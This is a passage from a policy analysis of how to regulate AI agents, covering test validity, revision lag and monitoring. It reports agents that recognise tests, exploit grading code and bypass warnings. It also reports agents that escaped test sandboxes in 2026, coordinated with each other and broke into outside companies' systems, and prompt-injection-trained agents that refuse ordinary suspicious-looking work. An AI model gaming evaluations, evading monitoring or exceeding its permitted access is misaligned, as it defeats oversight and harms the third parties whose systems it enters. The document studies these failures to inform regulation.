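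Coglianese calls the fourth problem tunnel vision. American regulators required child-resistant containers for medicines, and manufacturers made bottles that many adults also struggled to open. Some adults left the bottles open, which increased the danger to children. The regulators later required containers that adults could open but children could not. Similarly, the early test for air bags used dummies the size of an average man, and bags that passed it created new risks for children and smaller adults.

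An agent can likewise become safer by one measure but less useful. Zorz reports that some agents trained to resist prompt injection stop working whenever data looks suspicious. Their users might switch to a less secure agent, much as people left their aspirin bottles open. A regulator can similarly address this by scoring useful work alongside resistance to attack. In the experiment Zorz describes, one model completed 65% of its ordinary tasks after the training, slightly more than the 62% it completed before, so security and usefulness can be compatible.

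### Agents that recognise the test

An AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to do this. In 2025, developers and outside researchers reported that leading models sometimes produced text saying that they were probably being tested. According to 鲍, OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models recognise tests more often as they become more capable, and that this makes test results a less reliable guide to how the models behave in real use.

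One of OpenAI's tests measured how often a model bypassed a restriction despite a warning, with no outside controls to stop it. GPT-6 Sol did so in 28% of cases, down from 34% for its predecessor. OpenAI cautioned that models sometimes mistook the test's obstacles for prompt injection. Some of the bypasses may therefore have happened because the test was confusing, and the score alone is not enough to predict how the model would treat a genuine warning in real use.

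Models can also interfere with their grading. METR reported in 2025 that some leading models raised their scores on programming tasks by exploiting the code that graded or timed them instead of solving the problem as asked. In another OpenAI test, two GPT-5.6 models exploited a badly configured automatic reviewer in 0.3% of cases, while the GPT-6 models never did.

More trials do not solve either problem. If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, 300,000 trials without a failure show only how it behaves in tests. Testers can make the tests more realistic, keep the grading code out of the agent's reach and compare the results with records from real use. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) asks NIST to support testing in highly realistic copies of working systems, so the developers' own association evidently considers current tests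 inadequate.

### What imperfect measures are good for

Supporters of measured outcomes can reply that a measurement may be useful even if it isn't good enough to justify a fine. In the competition that CAISI helped to analyse, models differed widely, and attacks that worked on the stronger models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A buyer could therefore use the results to choose a more resistant model without expecting the exact rates to hold in practice.

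Near-misses allow similar comparisons over time. Suppose a company's agents take two million actions a month, and a holding period catches 40 unauthorised deletions one month and 80 the next, after an update. Chance alone would almost never produce such a jump, so the company should investigate the update. If it lost no databases in either month, it could not have detected the change by counting actual losses.

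Real use can also supply far more trials than a laboratory. A supplier whose agents complete 300,000 tasks a day could in principle collect enough failure-free tasks in a day to show 99.999% reliability. This evidence is sound only if someone would notice the failures, which again depends on monitoring.

These numbers become less trustworthy once a regulator punishes companies for bad ones. A firm that owes a fine for each reported near-miss will probably report fewer. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton recommend a system like American aviation's, in which people report incidents anonymously so that others can learn from them. They also want organisations to set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it leaves testing, though they warn that companies can game the scores and that a good score does not guarantee safety.

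### Voluntary targets and mandated controls

A voluntary framework can use weak measures because nobody is penalized when a noisy score falls below a threshold. But a company that sets its own target can also choose the test, and "99% resistance" to a list of last year's attacks may mean very little. Buyers would learn more if suppliers had to say which version they tested, how many distinct techniques they tried and how many attempts each attacker had. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes setting minimum scores before testing begins and reporting each measure separately. This would stop a company from lowering the pass mark after a bad result or hiding a dangerous weakness in a good average.

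Supporters of mandated controls have to prove both that a control does what the rule says and that it prevents harm. An inspector can establish in an afternoon that a 48-hour holding period delays deletions. But the delay saves data only if somebody notices the mistake within that time, so the regulator should also count how many held deletions people cancel. An approval prompt can function correctly and still fail to prevent harm, because people approve most of the dangerous commands they see. A law requiring companies to train models against prompt injection would be harder still to justify, because checking the training's effect raises all the problems of measuring resistance to attack.

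For narrow functions, a regulator could require controls and still judge them by results. It could already require a company to restore a deleted database within an hour, because a drill would show whether the company can, whichever model the agent uses. It could also require that a forbidden command never take effect and let the company choose the software that blocks it. Both would be performance standards for the systems around the agent. A comparable standard for the agent's own behaviour would need tests that the agent cannot recognise and that stay reliable under new attacks, and nobody has built those yet.

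## Which approach keeps up when agents change quickly

Mandates go out of date, which is TechNet's main objection to them, but so do voluntary frameworks. The comparison therefore depends on revision lag, the time between a change in the technology and the matching change in a rule or framework. A long lag does little harm if agents change slowly, or if a safeguard works equally well on weak and capable agents.

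### How fast agents are improving

The most widely cited measure comes from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes people when the agent succeeds at it half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are and doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

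METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 197 days over the whole period measured. At the faster rate, the horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year and more than 300-fold in three years. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data, lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview the following April. For an owner who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five, the horizons fall to 49 minutes and 3.1 hours.

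Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar method for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models beat both trends. A newer version of Mythos Preview, one of those two models, also completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. A law that required one test for each named model could miss such an improvement.

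The best models are now too capable for the tests to measure reliably. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. The estimates also depend on how METR treats cheating. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) said that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

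Critics of METR's figures mostly dispute how long the horizons are and what they mean for ordinary work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling of the horizon therefore doesn't always represent the same gain in ability.

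AI companies' internal figures are lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegate to them, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks of one kind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that extrapolating METR's trend gives a time horizon at 80% success that is 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observes in its own work. If Naam is right, regulators have more time than METR's chart implies, but agents are still improving over months while most laws take years.

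None of these figures measures how quickly a safeguard becomes less effective. A 48-hour holding period delays a deletion however capable the agent is. A filter that looks for suspicious wording will probably catch less as attackers and agents find new wording. A sandbox is in between, because it works until an agent becomes capable enough to find a flaw in it.

### How long revisions take

| Instrument | History | Typical lag |
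|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework (voluntary) | Versions in February 2014, April 2018 and February 2024 | Four years, then almost six |
| EU duties for high-risk AI (binding) | Proposed in April 2021, now due in December 2027 and August 2028 | More than six years from proposal to use |
| Drone flights beyond the pilot's sight (binding) | Fixed limits in 2016, replacement still not final in early December 2026 | More than ten years |
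| Pipeline security directives (binding) | Reissued roughly yearly since 2021 | About a year |
| CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws (binding on federal agencies) | New entries in most weeks | Days or weeks |

The slowest and the fastest instruments in the table are both binding, so legal force does not explain the lag. CISA can add one line to a list under an existing order, while the FAA had to redesign a whole system of permissions. NIST does not need a legislature's approval, but it consults widely before changing a document that thousands of organisations use. It can publish supplements sooner, as it did with its draft profile for AI.

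NIST's framework can also adapt faster than its version dates suggest, because a company that uses it well updates its own profiles whenever its systems change, without waiting for NIST. But a company that downloaded version 1.1 in 2018 and never looked at it again could have gone almost six years without a prompt to reconsider.

The EU's delay is different because it resulted from late technical standards. Its high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as education and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by a year. The risk-management duty in Article 9 had not become obsolete, since it does not name any technology. A broadly worded law may still apply as technology changes, but protect nobody while companies wait for the details.

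### A model of ageing controls

A simple model can show when revision lag matters most. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a study.

Suppose a law requires a control that stops 80% of one type of failure on the day the law takes effect, and 90% of firms comply. The law then prevents 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of those failures. Suppose also that the control's value halves every year as agents and attackers change. After *t* years, protection is 0.72 × e^(−λ*t*), where λ is 0.693, the rate that produces a halving each year. If the government replaces the control every *T* years with one that is as good as the first was when new, average protection over the period is

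0.72 × (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*).

With a revision every three years, the average is about 0.30. With a revision every year, it is about 0.52.

Now suppose half of firms adopt a voluntary framework and keep up with current practice, which stops 60% of the failures. Protection is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, the same as under the mandate revised every three years. The table below varies how quickly the mandated control ages. The last two columns add a one-year drafting delay between when officials choose the control and when it becomes compulsory.

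| Control loses half its value in | Revised yearly | Revised every 3 years | Yearly, with drafting delay | Every 3 years, with drafting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 year | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 2 years | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Never | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Drafting delays make a mandate much less effective. If a control's value halves each year, even a mandate revised annually does worse than the voluntary framework when each version takes a year to write. Officials would have to finish each version within about nine and a half months for the mandate to do better.

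This result reverses if the mandate requires a control that stays effective as agents change. Logging is a good candidate, because a record of what an agent did is as useful for a new model as for an old one. Logs do not stop failures themselves, so the 80% would have to represent something else, such as the share of failures that staff could trace and correct. The mandate would then achieve 0.72 however rarely the government revised it. With 90% compliance, a durable control would match the framework even if it stopped only a third of failures.

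Delay reduces protection even for a durable control, because firms may do nothing until the law applies. If a legislature postponed such a control by 16 months, average protection over three years would fall from 0.72 to 0.40. The mandate would still provide more protection than the framework.

The comparison also depends on assumptions about the framework. The framework reaches 0.30 only if its users keep their practice current. If they followed only the published text, and the text lost value at the same rate over six years, the average would be about 0.07. The assumption that half of firms adopt the framework is a guess, because the government has rarely been able to measure how many organisations use NIST's existing one. The voluntary approach would reach 0.15 at 25% adoption and 0.48 at 80%.

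Frequent revision has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Small companies may struggle to follow a rule that changes every year. If compliance fell from 90% to 60%, annual revision would achieve about 0.35 instead of 0.52, only slightly better than the framework. By Kaplow's reasoning, a rule that lasts one year also has less time to recover the cost of writing it. Real controls may also fail suddenly. One published trick can defeat a filter overnight, when the next annual revision may still be months away.

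### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on hacking exercises, including some with no known solution. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and, in most cases, no contact with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got around both restrictions, shared what they found and searched other companies' systems for answers. They entered Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. 93% of the exercises they discussed with each other came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

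An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what these signs meant, and testing resumed after repairs. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers from 11 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI discovered the activity through an alert on 19 July and disclosed its role two days later. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, alongside a 91-page analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune (2026).

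OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. An outside company's test environment had a live internet connection that neither company knew about, and Anthropic had told Claude that there was none. Claude mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In one case an older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped.

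Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, and the two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, dating from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The Office of Representative Casar, a Democratic congressman, objected in a letter to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic started looking only after another company's failure became public, though it might reply that it had kept the transcripts and did catch the incidents.

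Other testers had similar problems. According to Soares, Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, after guessing credentials that it treated as permitted. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Meta's agents also hacked companies after being given internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model then took unauthorised actions online. Moving dangerous tests from companies to governments would therefore not be enough to make them safe.

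The two companies that had published full accounts changed their practice within about six weeks of understanding the problem. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest planned training run of that type and built more isolated sandboxes. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all tool-using training and tests of its more capable models. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, then built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, according to the International Bar Association. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that Anthropic planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers mainly to security work.

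### What each approach would have required beforehand

No US agency had finished guidance or rules for agents by July, so the fair comparison is between what the guidance and the rules would probably have contained.

| Approach | Anthropic: an open internet connection | OpenAI: unknown flaws in a tested sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | Access limits and monitoring, if the company included its test environments | The same |
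| Prescriptive rule | Isolation, which an inspector could check by trying to go online | Isolation, which the sandbox might have passed, and perhaps monitoring |
| Management duty | An assessment of what the agent could reach, including at outside testers | A plan for what to do if the sandbox failed |

A prescriptive rule looks best in Anthropic's case. An inspector, or anyone at either company, could have found the open connection in minutes by trying to load a web page. A voluntary framework would have recommended the same precaution, but Anthropic says a test range containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk. A company that believed the range was low-risk could have left it out of its profile or given it little space in a plan.

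OpenAI's case is harder for every approach. The company had tested its sandbox, but the agents got past it through flaws nobody knew about. Under a rule requiring certified isolation, the sandbox would still have had a valid certificate on the day it failed. Monitoring would have done better. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company was already monitoring much of its training and most of its staff's coding agents, but not these tests.

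That suggests a rule that could stay current without revision. A legislature could require developers to monitor their internal tests at least as closely as they monitor any other use of their agents. Whenever a company improved its monitoring elsewhere, the minimum for tests would rise too. The rule would have to distinguish monitoring from safeguards that alter a model's behaviour, because testers often remove those safeguards to see what the model can do. The rule would also give companies a reason to monitor less elsewhere, so the law would still need an absolute minimum.

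A management duty might have helped OpenAI respond to the signs its staff saw in May, if its plan had specified who must be told about them. But California's version did not cover the July incident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that Europe's power to order a model off the market is a limited remedy, because a company can say it has already switched to another model. He wants regulators to specify what they could demand instead, such as limits on internet access until a developer has fixed the problem.

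The companies made changes faster than any government did. California served its subpoena on OpenAI and the White House published its accord on the same day in late September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The companies' speed is good evidence that they can revise their safeguards quickly after a public failure. But several of the incidents had gone unnoticed for months, so it is weak evidence that they will do so in time.

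### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has also acted within days, without a framework or a published rule. In May it seemed unsure what it wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their most powerful models before release, and that the announcement then disappeared from the department's website. Anthropic was already restricting Mythos to a small group of organisations because of the model's hacking ability.

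The June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. On 12 June, after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. Also after the order, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

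This restriction helped officials keep up with technology because they did not have to predict a danger years ahead or write a standard for it, and they could lift the restriction once they were satisfied. But developers that want to comply need to know what is expected, and the restriction gave other companies no outcome to aim for or control to install. Two companies with equally risky models could not be confident of equal treatment. Restricting access to finished models would also have done little about the main model in OpenAI's July incident, because the company was using that model only internally.

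### Ways to shorten the lag

An expiry date forces officials to review a rule. The pipeline directives have expiry dates, and each renewal has given TSA a chance to change them. In the model, moving from three-year to one-year revisions raises protection from 0.30 to 0.52, but only if officials replace the ageing control rather than renew the old text. A useful law can also lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks, expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. Congress revived it about six weeks later. For durable controls such as logging, an expiry date adds this risk and brings little benefit.

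Emergency directives nearly eliminate the drafting delay. On 13 December 2020, the day that an espionage operation using SolarWinds' network software became public, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected products and report back by noon the next day. A similar directive for AI agents might order companies to cancel a type of access token or disconnect a faulty tool. The June action is a reason to define this power carefully. A statute could require the agency to publish its reasons, say what a company must do to have the order lifted, and end the order after perhaps 60 days unless it adopts an ordinary rule. The agency would still make mistakes, and an order to switch off a widely used agent could interrupt hospitals or payments.

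Legislatures can also put the details that change fastest in an annex that officials may update. This approach worked for CISA's catalogue, which grew for more than four years while the order behind it stayed the same. Similarly, Article 7 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the high-risk list unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight areas already listed, so it could not use this power to cover coding agents in general. The annex is flexible only where the drafters expected change. A broader power would adapt better but would let officials make decisions that many people think belong to elected legislators.

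Regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials that the Competitive Enterprise Institute proposed, can improve a rule by showing officials which controls work before they require them, but they do not necessarily produce the rule sooner. The FAA learned from more than 1,000 drone waivers and still took years to propose a general rule. Companies that volunteer for supervision may also be more careful than others, so a control that works for them may work less well at other companies. A regulator could limit the delay by committing in advance that, within six months of a trial's end, it will publish the results and either propose a rule or explain why none is needed.

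Officials learn from incident reports when a control has stopped working, which is hard to predict from a chart of agents' abilities. Disclosures also help other companies. Anthropic, for example, began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Reporting deadlines would not have brought the incidents of 2026 to light much sooner, because the companies disclosed them soon after finding them. OpenAI went public two days after the decisive alert, and Anthropic did so six days after finding its first three cases. Before that, the failures had gone unrecognised for between eight days and seven months. A reporting law for agents would therefore need to make companies look for failures. It could require them to keep complete logs of their agents' actions and to search those logs whenever another company reports a new kind of failure.
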